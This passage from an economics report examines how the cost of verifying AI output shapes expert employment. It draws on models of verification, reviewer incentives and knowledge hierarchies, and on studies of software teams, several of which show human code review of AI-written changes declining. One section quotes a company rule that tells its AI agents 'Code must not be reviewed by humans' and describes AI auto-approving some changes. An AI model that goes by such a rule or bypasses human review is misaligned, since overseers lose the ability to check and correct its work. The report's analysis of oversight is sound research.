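Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make this difficulty the centre of their model. Each task has a cost to automate, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. It also has a cost to verify, which they define as

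expert's wage × time until the true outcome shows ÷ expert's experience

Doubling computing power halves the cost of automating each task but doesn't change the cost of verifying the result. A firm automates a task when AI is cheaper than a worker's wage, and verifies the result when checking costs less than the firm is willing to spend on it. Tasks fall into four zones, depending on which of these two conditions they meet.

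| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

As computing gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. Those that people can check at reasonable cost become safe to automate. The others enter the Runaway Risk Zone, where AI can do the work for almost nothing but checking that it was done properly is too expensive.

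Catalini and colleagues think this explains why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first, since people can judge the results in seconds. A programmer learns of a compiler error in milliseconds, but it can take years to learn whether a venture capital investment was good. The model counts that whole wait as a cost of verification, even if reading the proposal takes an afternoon, because the expert who approved it remains responsible until the outcome is known. Experience helps experts judge sooner, but it may not make their reviews cheaper. If an expert works twice as fast but charges three times as much per hour, each check costs 50% more. Catalini and colleagues also argue that automation will make experienced reviewers scarcer by removing the junior work that trains them.

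Verification is the bottleneck in Catalini and colleagues' model, unlike in the CES example. The model combines machine and human capacity with an elasticity of substitution of 1, at which a tenfold increase in machine input would more than triple output. Output falls short of that because only AI work that people can afford to verify counts as productive. The rest still uses resources, and it may look productive for years before its faults appear.

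The model has weaknesses as a forecast. The paper illustrates it with examples but does not estimate how many tasks fall into each zone. It also counts any check a machine can perform, such as a software test, as part of execution. Human verification is then whatever checking machines cannot yet do, so the model can explain why that checking matters but not how much of it there will be.

Economists disagree about how long human judgment will remain necessary. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models a worker who keeps improving a product until they can't think of another improvement. If the chance of spotting another improvement is γ and each one is worth V, the process is worth V × γ/(1 − γ). That is V for someone who spots the next improvement half the time and 9V for someone who does so 90 percent of the time. A tool that doubles V doubles the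 gap between the two workers, from 8 to 16 times the original V. Better tools therefore make the judgment needed to spot improvements more valuable. They may even make full automation less likely, because the firm would have to specify that judgment in advance to automate the work fully.

Catalini and colleagues regard this human advantage as temporary. Experts who correct AI leave a record that developers can use to train the next system. Each expert still has a reason to accept the work, since a competitor would otherwise take the fee.

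### Paying people to look closely

A firm that can afford reviewers still has to get them to read carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, argue that this becomes more expensive as AI improves. According to Wharton, they call this the human-AI contracting paradox. The employer cannot see how carefully someone reads, so it pays for results. But when AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything unread gets nearly the same results as one who checks.

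Suppose a careful check takes effort that the reviewer values at $5 and catches every mistake, and the firm pays only for correct items. If AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, checking raises the reviewer's chance of being paid from 90 to 100 percent, so the firm must pay $50 per correct item to make the effort worthwhile. The required payment rises to $500 at an error rate of 1 percent and $5,000 at 0.1 percent. The reviewer would receive most of this money even without checking, because the AI is usually right.

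Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that when pay rises linearly with accuracy, the cost of sustaining a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More complex payment schemes can slow this growth, but if they depend only on observed accuracy, the cost still grows without limit as p approaches zero.

Yin and colleagues also propose planting errors to solve this problem. If the firm inserts a known mistake into one item in 20 and pays $100 for each one caught, checking earns the reviewer an average of $5 per item however good the AI is. In the example, this replaces a payment of $500 or $5,000. It works only if reviewers can't tell planted mistakes from real ones, so they suggest using errors the AI made in the past.

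The proofs also assume that reviewers cannot be fined. If a reviewer had to pay $500 for each missed error, $5 of effort would be worthwhile at an error rate of 1 percent, and the firm would need to pay only an ordinary fee. Few data labellers would sign such a contract, but doctors and auditors face similar penalties, since they can lose their licence and clients can sue them. The paradox is therefore likely to be most severe for low-paid, anonymous checking and milder in the established professions.

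Where motivating reviewers remains expensive, Bastani and Cachon expect some firms to limit their use of AI and others to rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures. Some may even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people alert. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon warns that the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better". *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that workers misjudge what AI can do, which also affects how carefully they check its work, so a more capable system doesn't always improve what people and AI produce together.

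### From scarce review to more reviewers

A shortage of reviewers creates jobs only if the firm loses something by going without the extra checking. Suppose AI drafts 1,000 reports a week and the staff can check 100. The firm could hire nine more reviewers for each one it has, as the optimistic argument implies. It could also release only the 100 checked reports, which would keep the current staff busy but create no new jobs. Or it could release all 1,000 after checking a sample, or without checking any.

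A firm can save money by sending out AI-written reports unread. If each report has a 2 percent chance of containing a mistake that does $50,000 of damage, the expected damage is $1,000 per report. A two-hour check at $100 an hour costs $200 and would find the mistake. A firm that had to pay for all the damage would order the check. But if clients and third parties bear nine tenths of the damage, the firm expects to lose only $100 per report, so it saves money by skipping the check, even though the check costs less than the total damage it would be expected to prevent.

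This is why Catalini and colleagues expect widespread unverified deployment. They add that buyers often can't tell checked work from unchecked work, so a careful firm may lose customers to a cheaper, careless one. Some of the benefit of checking also goes to other firms, through better tools and shared knowledge of how AI fails. They propose strict liability, compulsory insurance and audit requirements, which would make firms pay for more of the damage and give them a reason to have work checked.

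Skipping a check is sometimes reasonable, however. If AI improves until the chance of a serious mistake is 0.2 percent, the total expected damage in the example drops to $100. A $200 check then costs more than it saves, even for a firm that bears the whole loss. Better AI can therefore remove the need for a reviewer without doing the reviewing itself, even before anyone settles whether AI should check AI.

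The CES example leaves these choices out. An elasticity of 0.25 describes a process in which machine output is worth little without matching human input. If customers accept unreviewed work, the firm has in effect replaced the reviewer, and the table's lower rows are a better guide. The elasticity therefore depends on the technology, the law and what buyers will accept.

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to still hire experts where failure is expensive for the firm itself, as in health care, financial services and defence, and to do without them where harm is spread thinly or hard to trace. The best-paid reviewers may gather in a few large firms that can afford to guarantee AI's work and compensate clients when it fails. They would be paid mainly for accepting responsibility, which could make each of them very valuable without creating many jobs.

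Even those firms will have to ration expert review, because AI output can grow much faster than the supply of experts. In the previous section's example, output had to grow fivefold to keep the same experts busy when they reviewed every report. If the firm checks only one report in ten, average review time per report falls from two hours to 0.2 hours, and output has to grow fiftyfold to keep them busy.

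## How the same automation can reduce the number of experts

Automation can raise the expertise a job requires by removing its easy tasks, or lower it by removing its hard ones. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) develops a theory of how this difference affects pay and employment, and tests it on four decades of American job descriptions. In the theory, neither kind of automation creates more jobs for experts.

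### Jobs as bundles of easy and hard tasks

The theory ranks tasks by the expertise they need and assumes that people can do any task up to their own level and none above it. An occupation combines tasks from many levels, and whoever holds the job must do all the tasks that a machine does not, because some are hard to hand to someone else. Professionals file their own travel expenses, for example, since only the traveller knows the reason for each cost. The hardest task that still needs a person therefore determines who can enter the occupation.

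In the model, automation starts with an occupation's easiest tasks and moves to harder ones. This helps the experts at first, because machines take over their supporting tasks and they get more done, while newcomers still can't compete with them. Their pay keeps rising until automation reaches the occupation's hardest task. Then anyone can do the remaining work, so newcomers arrive, employment jumps and pay falls abruptly to the level of unskilled work. In this model, rising pay is therefore a poor guide to how safe a profession is.

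### Measuring expertise by the rarity of words

To test the theory, Autor and Thompson needed to know how much expertise each task requires. They inferred it from the words in official task descriptions. Specialists coin words for things they discuss often and other people rarely mention, so a description full of uncommon words from one field probably describes specialised work. Each word scores

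100 − 10 × (log₁₀ U + 4)

where U is roughly its frequency per million words, adjusted for how widely it is spread across subjects. "Luminance" scores 69.5 and "color", which is almost a thousand times as common, scores 39. A task's expertise is the average score of its words, leaving out the likes of "the" and "of", and an occupation's is the average of its tasks.

The method produces some odd scores. Putting inspection stickers on cars scores 2.4 standard deviations above the average occupation, while building web-based tools for bioinformatics scores only 0.3 above. Executives score too low because their job descriptions are vague. On average, though, the scores track pay. Occupations scoring one standard deviation higher paid about 18 percent more in 1980 and 36 percent more in 2018, and over half of this relationship remains after allowing for workers' education.

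Autor and Thompson then compared the US government's 1977 catalogue of occupational tasks with its 2018 successor. They used a language model to match descriptions with similar meanings, and counted unmatched tasks from 1977 as removed and those from 2018 as added. File clerks, for instance, stopped punching data onto cards and started entering it into computers. About two thirds of all removed tasks were routine, and more than three quarters of the added ones involved abstract work. They related these changes to pay and employment in 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018.

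### Two kinds of clerk

Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, so a simple measure of exposure to automation would have predicted similar outcomes for both. Accounting clerks lost tasks such as recording transactions and reconciling bank statements, which left them largely with problem-solving that needed training. Inventory clerks no longer had to compute prices or check stock against specifications, but they kept the counting, weighing and stocking, which most people can do.

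| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Employment, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Real hourly pay, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Real hourly pay, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks' hourly pay rose 39 percent, but almost a third of their jobs disappeared. If average hours stayed the same, employers' total spending on them fell by about 5 percent in real terms. For the clerks who kept their jobs, computers had made the work more demanding and better paid. In contrast, the number of inventory clerk jobs nearly tripled, while pay fell 13 percent.

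The same pattern appears across all the occupations, but it is much weaker. The table shows the estimated effect of each of two changes, holding the other constant and comparing occupations within the same broad group.

| Change in an occupation's tasks | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8% | −5.1% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

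When a job starts to require more expertise, each worker earns more, but employment falls by more than pay rises, so total spending on the occupation drops by roughly 3 percent. The pattern also holds when only removed tasks are counted, which is the closest match to automation. Losing enough easy tasks to raise an occupation's average expertise by 0.1 standard deviations is associated with 1.5 percent higher pay and about 7 percent lower employment. Losing hard tasks has the reverse effect.

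The bottom row is more favorable to Shipper's view. On these estimates, an occupation that gained 10 percent more tasks while its average expertise rose by 0.1 standard deviations would employ about 9 percent more people and pay them about 5 percent more. So both the number of experts and their pay can rise if new tasks are added fast enough to outweigh the higher barrier to entry.

### How far to trust the estimates

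Changes in expertise alone explain only about 2 percent of the variation in employment growth across occupations and 3 to 4 percent of the variation in pay growth. A rise of 0.1 standard deviations is historically large, since the average rise was less than 0.01 per decade. The employment effect in the table is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 9 percent.

These are correlations, so Autor and Thompson also ran a test closer to cause and effect. They calculated how each occupation's average expertise would have changed had it lost all its routine tasks after 1977, and used that figure to predict changes in pay and employment. It predicted pay well, but it predicted employment only after they dropped four occupations whose employment had collapsed: telephone operators, office-machine operators and two groups of factory machine operators. They argue that these cases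 violate the model's assumption that every job keeps some tasks that machines cannot do. That is a fair reason to exclude them from a test of the model, but it makes the result less reassuring about AI, which might take over whole jobs. The test also leaves out bank tellers, because the researchers classified all of a teller's tasks as routine.

The model assumes elastic demand, so the relative employment of accounting clerks falls only because few people qualify. But Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation, that demand for bookkeeping became saturated. The rise in clerks' average pay doesn't rule this out. Weak demand normally pushes pay down, but the average can also rise because the least skilled clerks left, and the data are too imprecise to separate that from a real increase for those who stayed. The distinction matters for experts today because training more of them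 would create more jobs if too few people qualify, but would only lower pay if demand is saturated.

### How many producers one expert can serve

Even if expertise stays scarce, each expert may be able to support more people. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) surveys the theory of how firms use experts' limited time. In the basic model, which Garicano published in 2000, workers face problems of varying difficulty. Teaching everyone to solve every problem would be expensive, so workers learn to solve the common ones and take the rest to an expert. Economists call this management by exception.

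Suppose each producer meets one problem a week and solves a share z of them alone. An expert spends h weeks on each problem that a producer brings. With n producers, the expert receives n(1 − z) problems a week, which take hn(1 − z) weeks of work. Because the expert has only one week of time per week, the largest number of producers one expert can serve is

n = 1/(h(1 − z))

If h is 0.5 and producers solve 80 percent of their problems, each expert can serve ten producers, and a firm with 100 producers needs ten experts. If AI helps the producers solve 95 percent, five problems a week reach the experts instead of 20. Each expert can then serve 40 producers, and the firm needs 2.5 experts. The remaining experts are as busy as before and see only the hardest cases. If AI also halved the time they spend on each case, the firm would need 1.25 experts.

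Lower prices are unlikely to restore the lost jobs. The firm would need 400 producers to keep all ten experts busy, so output would have to quadruple. But most of its labour cost is producers' wages, and it still needs as many producers per unit of output. If producers earn $40 an hour and experts $100, labour costs per unit fall by only 15 percent. For a price cut of that size to quadruple sales, the price elasticity of demand would have to be about 8.5.

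The same formula can also support Shipper's view. Suppose AI lets 50 people from other departments start producing too, but they solve only 70 percent of their problems. They bring the other 15 problems to the experts each week. Added to the original five, that makes 20, enough to restore all ten jobs. The engineers at Every who receive half-working code from colleagues are in a similar position. Expert employment would also recover if the original five problems were so hard that each took two weeks instead of half a week.

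A more basic limitation is that management by exception works only if producers know when they need help. In the model, nobody mistakes an unsolved problem for a solved one. But AI can give a wrong answer that looks right, and then nobody takes it to the expert. If the expert has to check everything instead, and checking each producer's weekly work takes a tenth of a week, one expert can serve ten producers whether they get 80 or 95 percent of the work right. Better AI then saves no expert time until the firm trusts it enough to stop checking everything.

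When teams can be larger, the best experts gain the most because they can apply their knowledge to more people's problems. Firms compete for them, and their pay rises. The standard for becoming an expert rises too, and people who narrowly miss it lose out. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg call this the shadow of superstars. They cite evidence that more knowledgeable lawyers in American law firms lead larger teams. This supports the theory's account of who manages whom, but it doesn't show how AI will affect the number of lawyers.

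### AI as producer and AI as expert

In the hierarchy examples above, people still did the producing, with help from AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) let AI take a position in the hierarchy. Their AI agents all have the same knowledge and can work alone, as producers, or as experts who answer questions. They assume that computing power is abundant, so human time remains the scarce resource.

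The effect on experts depends on what share of problems the AI can solve. The figures below follow from the model's equations in two of the paper's illustrative cases. In both, people's knowledge is spread evenly, from those who can solve no problems to those who can solve all of them, and h is again 0.5. Pay is in units of output.

| | Without AI | AI solves 42.5% of problems | AI solves 85% of problems |
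|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who work as experts | 24% | 47% | 15% |
| Pay of the least knowledgeable person | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Pay of the most knowledgeable person | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The weaker AI replaces producers. It does routine work cheaply but fails on more than half of the problems it meets, which leaves many for experts to solve. People who used to be producers move up to help. A standard economic model thus produces the result Shipper predicts. The least knowledgeable people lose, because they now compete with AI for routine work and the best experts spend their time helping machines.

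The stronger AI can solve more problems than the weakest human experts and replaces them. Those experts go back to routine work, while the remaining experts supervise larger teams. The least knowledgeable people gain from cheap advice, and the most knowledgeable gain from cheap, capable assistants. The people who lose are in the middle, such as someone who can solve exactly as many problems as the AI, whose pay falls from 1.00 to 0.85.

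So if AI improves steadily, the number of experts could rise for some time and then fall. A company that hires experts while its AI still needs frequent help may be accurately reporting the rise, but its experience would be weak evidence of what happens later. The timing would also differ between countries. Ide and Talamàs point out that the same AI may replace producers in an economy with a highly knowledgeable workforce and replace experts in a poorer one, where the standard for expert work is lower.

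Even the displaced experts in this model find other work, but only because Ide and Talamàs assume that there are more opportunities to produce than people and machines can take up. In an extension that relaxes this assumption, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed when computing power exceeds the available opportunities. That would be 85 percent of people in the last column of the table. The most knowledgeable people still have jobs solving the problems that AI cannot.

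An AI that can only give advice doesn't compete with producers, so the least knowledgeable people gain more from it than from autonomous AI. It does compete with the top experts as an adviser, and it can't do routine work for them, so they earn less than they would with autonomous AI. Total output is also lower. Ide and Talamàs suggest that this limit on what the AI can do is why experiments with AI assistants often find the largest benefits among novices, and they warn against assuming the same of AI that does the work itself.

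Ranking everyone on a single scale of knowledge leaves out one source of demand for experts. In these hierarchies, an expert who ranks above the AI knows everything it knows. *The Turing Valley* (2024) gives knowledge several dimensions, so a person and an AI can each know things the other doesn't. Suppose solving a problem takes both legal and technical knowledge, and the amount needed of each is drawn evenly and independently between 0 and 1. A lawyer with 0.9 legal and 0.4 technical knowledge solves 36 percent of problems, and an AI with 0.5 and 0.9 solves 45 percent. If they can fully combine their knowledge, they solve 81 percent. The lawyer can therefore add a lot of value even to an AI that solves more problems alone.

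### When firms redraw the jobs

Firms can also change which tasks belong to which job, a choice Gans models in the 2026 paper on task bundling. A job's pay depends on its most expert task, so giving an expert easy work means paying expert wages for it. But giving that work to someone else adds a different labor cost, because the new person must first reconstruct what the expert already knows about the case. Firms draw the boundaries between jobs where these two costs balance.

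Suppose a case needs two hours of document work. A lawyer earning $100 an hour could do it for $200. An assistant earning $40 an hour would need an extra hour to learn the background but would cost only $120, so the firm employs an assistant. Then AI reduces the document work to 15 minutes of operating the tool. The lawyer can do that for $25, while the assistant, who still needs an hour to learn the background, would cost $50. The firm gives the tool to the lawyer and no longer needs the assistant.

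Gans calls this bundle protection. The lawyer does slightly more work but isn't paid more unless the market price of legal expertise changes. The firm now employs fewer people, a harm that counting only lawyers would miss.

Small differences in technology can reverse the outcome. If the tool had a standard interface that required no knowledge of the case, the assistant could operate it for $10 and would keep the task. The assistant would also keep it if AI summarised the case well enough to catch them up in ten minutes, at a total cost of about $17. Gans notes that AI can in this way change how tasks are divided between jobs by making work easier to hand over, without automating any of it.

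Redrawing jobs may also change which people count as experts. In an earlier abstract of the paper, Gans observes that a skill that had no effect on pay before AI can become the most important one afterwards, while the skill that used to determine pay can become irrelevant. A firm might then need the same number of experts as before, but different people.

### What has to be true for expert numbers to fall

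Automation can reduce the number of experts only if demand responds weakly to lower prices. Otherwise, extra sales could employ the experts it displaces. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) find that this matters most in jobs whose tasks firms can easily separate. In these jobs, AI takes over some tasks and narrows the job, and it replaces labour once demand for the product is inelastic enough. Where firms cannot separate the tasks, AI improves the work, but a person stays in the job and keeps a share of the revenue.

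For the number of experts to fall, each expert must also be able to review and take responsibility for much more work than before. This can happen because fewer pieces need review, because each review takes less time, or because the firm accepts less checking. Otherwise, the need for experts grows as fast as output.

If AI takes over the hard tasks, the number of experts can fall only if less-trained workers are able to enter the occupation. Their arrival can increase total employment while reducing the number of experts, so headcounts alone would be misleading. Professional licensing can keep these workers out even when the work no longer needs the training, because the law still reserves it for people who qualified under the old rules. But licensing offers little protection if AI takes over the easy tasks instead, because a firm can then cut staff by giving each licensed expert more work,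 without hiring any newcomers.

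## Software teams after AI began writing the code

Programmers were among the first to hand production over to AI, and their tools record almost every step of the work, so software offers the best test of these mechanisms. A programmer saves finished pieces of work as commits, bundles them into a pull request, and normally waits for a colleague to review it before merging it into the shared code. The team periodically packages the merged code as a numbered release. If people are the bottleneck in the later steps, AI should raise output far more at the early steps than at the later ones.

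### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. They combined public records with private data from Microsoft, GitHub's owner, on the use of its Copilot tools. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because developers in the same year who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately. They then compared how much each developer's output had changed from its earlier average.

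The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete, available from 2022, suggests code as the programmer types. Interactive agents, which arrived in early 2025, write and edit code while the programmer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task unsupervised and submit a pull request. The table shows the percentage rise in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. For autonomous agents, it counts only the work the agents submitted themselves.

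| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured |

Summaries of the study say that releases rose by either 20 or 30 percent. The 20 percent is the effect of interactive agents alone. The 30 percent also includes the effect of autocomplete, so it combines estimates from people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and others who adopted agents in 2025. Autonomous agents add nothing to it because they can't publish a release themselves. The effect of interactive agents also varied by tool. Releases rose 29 percent among people who adopted Anthropic's Claude Code, but hardly at all among those who adopted OpenAI's Codex or Copilot's interactive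 agent, though the Copilot estimate is imprecise.

People may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. To check, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to GitHub Pro, a paid subscription without AI features, and found no lasting effect on commits. Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a lasting 23 percent rise in commits, far below the 109 percent for interactive agents. So most of the coding gain is probably real. The number of releases is harder to interpret, because one release can contain a single fix or fifty new features. A team that kept its monthly schedule but put twice as much into each release would show no gain in releases.

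### What an elasticity of 0.25 implies

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a chain of CES functions. Each step combines the output of the step before with human effort, such as review and design. If the earlier step's output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the next step's output grows by a factor of

(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ)

Here θ is the percentage by which a step's output rises when the previous step delivers one percent more, and σ and ρ have the same meaning as in the earlier CES example. The researchers fitted θ and σ to the autocomplete results alone, because autocomplete helps only with writing lines of code. The best fit was a θ of about 0.75 and a σ of about 0.25.

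With these values, the formula predicts that 228 percent more lines of code lead to 54 percent more files, 30 percent more commits and 9 percent more releases. The measured increases were 51, 36 and 10 percent. Even if autocomplete had produced unlimited lines of code, releases would have risen by less than 10 percent under the formula.

Demirer and colleagues found that a model in which agents only write lines of code predicts far too few files, commits and pull requests, so agents must also have helped with later steps. They conclude that the bottleneck moves closer to the finished product as the tools improve. An elasticity estimated from the tools of 2022 may therefore overstate how much today's teams depend on human effort.

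The researchers call the estimate suggestive because they fitted two numbers to five data points and assumed that the same two apply at every step. They also didn't observe anyone's hours or pay. The human effort that limits releases could be review, design, testing or deciding what to release, and a low elasticity doesn't show that firms are buying more of any of these.

### More apps, but no more use

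More releases create lasting work only if people want the software, so Demirer and colleagues looked at app stores. Apple's store added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month before the agents arrived and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026, and Google's Play Store partly recovered from a long decline.

Use of new apps did not keep up with the number launched. In all three stores, the apps launched each month attracted no more ratings or downloads in their first three months than earlier, often smaller groups had. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. Either way, customers responded less strongly than the break-even calculation requires. But the store data exclude software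 that companies commission or write for themselves, for which demand may be quite different.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) covers that part of the market, with data on 718 firms from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. After a firm adopted agents, its programmers wrote 30 percent more lines of code and submitted 23 percent more pull requests. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent more changes back for revision. The number of tasks the firm completed did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12 percent. Unlike the GitHub study, this one measures review directly, so it gives better evidence that review is part of the bottleneck.

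### METR's trials

A 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that AI could slow down even coding. METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task, and they took about 19 percent longer when they could. They had expected AI to make them faster. But the trial tested the tools available from February to June 2025, so its result is now mainly of historical interest.

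METR began a second trial that August. METR (2026) estimates that developers who returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 percent less. Both uncertainty ranges include zero. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why these figures probably understate the gain. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. METR's timings were also unreliable for people who ran several agents at once.

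The latest results compare AI models with each other rather than with unaided work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. Those with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This suggests that human time per task is still falling quickly as models improve. All these trials timed only the person doing the task, so they did not measure the time a colleague would later spend on review.

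### The firm that ordered twice as much code

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The paper treats its results as an upper bound on what a typical firm could expect, because the company set no limit on spending for AI tools.

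The company reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when about 90 percent were labeled as AI-written. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. The researchers compared each developer before and after adoption with colleagues in the same months, and attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to AI use. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for everyone at once, and the researchers can't tell how much of it AI caused.

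With more developers also submitting code, the company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The company handled the extra work mainly by changing how it reviewed code.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
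| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without commenting. Late in the period, the company also began letting AI review and automatically approve some changes.

Waiting times for pull requests rose and then fell. Among those that a human reviewer commented on, the slowest tenth at first took more than about 63 hours to get through. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Waiting times for all pull requests recovered further, but only because more of them skipped this kind of review. AI-written changes also took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

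Quality did not visibly collapse. The company merged 85 percent of pull requests at the end, down from 91 percent. Reverts, which undo a merged change, became a slightly smaller share of the total, though each developer made about 1.4 times as many. This evidence makes a sudden drop in quality unlikely, but it can't rule out a slow one because it doesn't cover outages, bugs that users found or how hard the code will be to maintain.

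Both sides of the debate can cite this company, because the number of reviews rose while the share of pull requests reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 by April 2026. On the percentages above, people reviewed 89 of the original 100 and about 211 of the 310, and the number they commented on rose from 39 to about 65. The additional code did create more work for reviewers, much as Shipper describes.

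But the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. If the company had kept its old standard and workload per reviewer, it would have needed about 3.1 times as many reviewers. It used 1.5 times as many, partly because each reviewer handled more and partly because AI did some of the checking. Both are among the ways, described in the previous section, that the number of experts can grow more slowly than output.

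### Keeping human review or forbidding it

Other organisations have set fixed rules for this trade-off. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) quotes the instructions that StrongDM, a security software company, gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." StrongDM and OpenAI have built systems in which agents develop software with little or no human involvement. Opponents of human review see it as the delay that keeps firms from benefiting fully from AI. Guidelines from Debian, a free operating system, and OWASP, a software security organisation, instead require human review of every pull request, citing security and the need for a person to take responsibility.

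Newman and colleagues studied how reviewers cope between these extremes at a large multinational software company where most developers use AI. They interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. The typical respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. About 9 percent of those contacted responded, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong feelings about code review.

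| Compared with the time before AI-written code | More or agree | Less or disagree |
|---|---|---|
| My review has shifted to higher-level concerns, such as design | 71% | 14% |
| Pull requests are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Keeping up with reviews is difficult | 56% | 22% |
| Review leaves me mentally drained | 56% | 24% |
| Authors cannot explain their own changes | 49% | 26% |
| My review is less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% |

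Some interviewees welcomed the shift to design, which resembles the promotion that optimists promise, because AI had already caught the small mistakes. Others used it to cope with more code than they could read. One complained that programmers in a hurry "want an approval, they don't want a review". Another said that reviewers could no longer trust a colleague's reputation, because they didn't know how much of the code that colleague had written or even read.

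Among respondents who answered questions about AI review, 78 percent said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68 percent said it had made them faster. Yet people who used it found it no easier to keep up with the backlog than people who didn't, and on average found it slightly harder. This doesn't show that AI review adds work, since people with a backlog have the most reason to try it. People also need to check the AI's reviews, as more than half of the respondents said AI comments missed important problems at least half the time.

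The most popular remedy was to make authors review their own work, with or without AI, before asking a colleague to review it. This might reduce total review time if authors catch mistakes faster than their colleagues do. It also shifts some of the work from reviewers to authors, whose time would not be counted in a study of review load.

Studies of public GitHub projects give conflicting evidence about how code review is changing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14 percent, about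 the same as for human-written ones. Human review was therefore recovering in these projects while it declined at the company He and colleagues studied.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as review. A developer who asks an agent for a change, reads the result and merges it could count as an independent reviewer of the agent's work or as an author approving their own. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40 percent of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if these developers count as independent reviewers, and less if they count as authors.

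### Who does the extra reviewing

In these companies, ordinary engineers review code as part of their job, so the extra work falls first on existing staff, and probably unevenly. Newman and colleagues' interviewees, who were mostly senior and reviewed a great deal, complained of repeated mistakes and disrespectful authors, whereas the wider survey found that both had become less common. A study by He and colleagues also found that a few people did so many reviews that they distorted the company's averages.

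In Newman and colleagues' survey, 34 percent of those asked how they cope said they now set aside more time for code review. In the same survey, 28 percent said review affected their other duties at least half the time, but the evidence that this had become more common was weak. Volunteer projects have a similar problem. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that open-source maintainers reviewed about 10 percent more pull requests after their projects adopted an AI reviewer.

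When senior engineers at He and colleagues' company adopted AI, they submitted about 42 percent more pull requests, even though one might expect them to write less code of their own as they review more. The increase was 39 percent for staff engineers, the next rank up, and 86 percent for managers, many of whom had written little code before. Since AI wrote most of the code by the end, senior people were probably typing less but were responsible for more code. Pull request counts don't show whether they spent fewer hours on their own projects.

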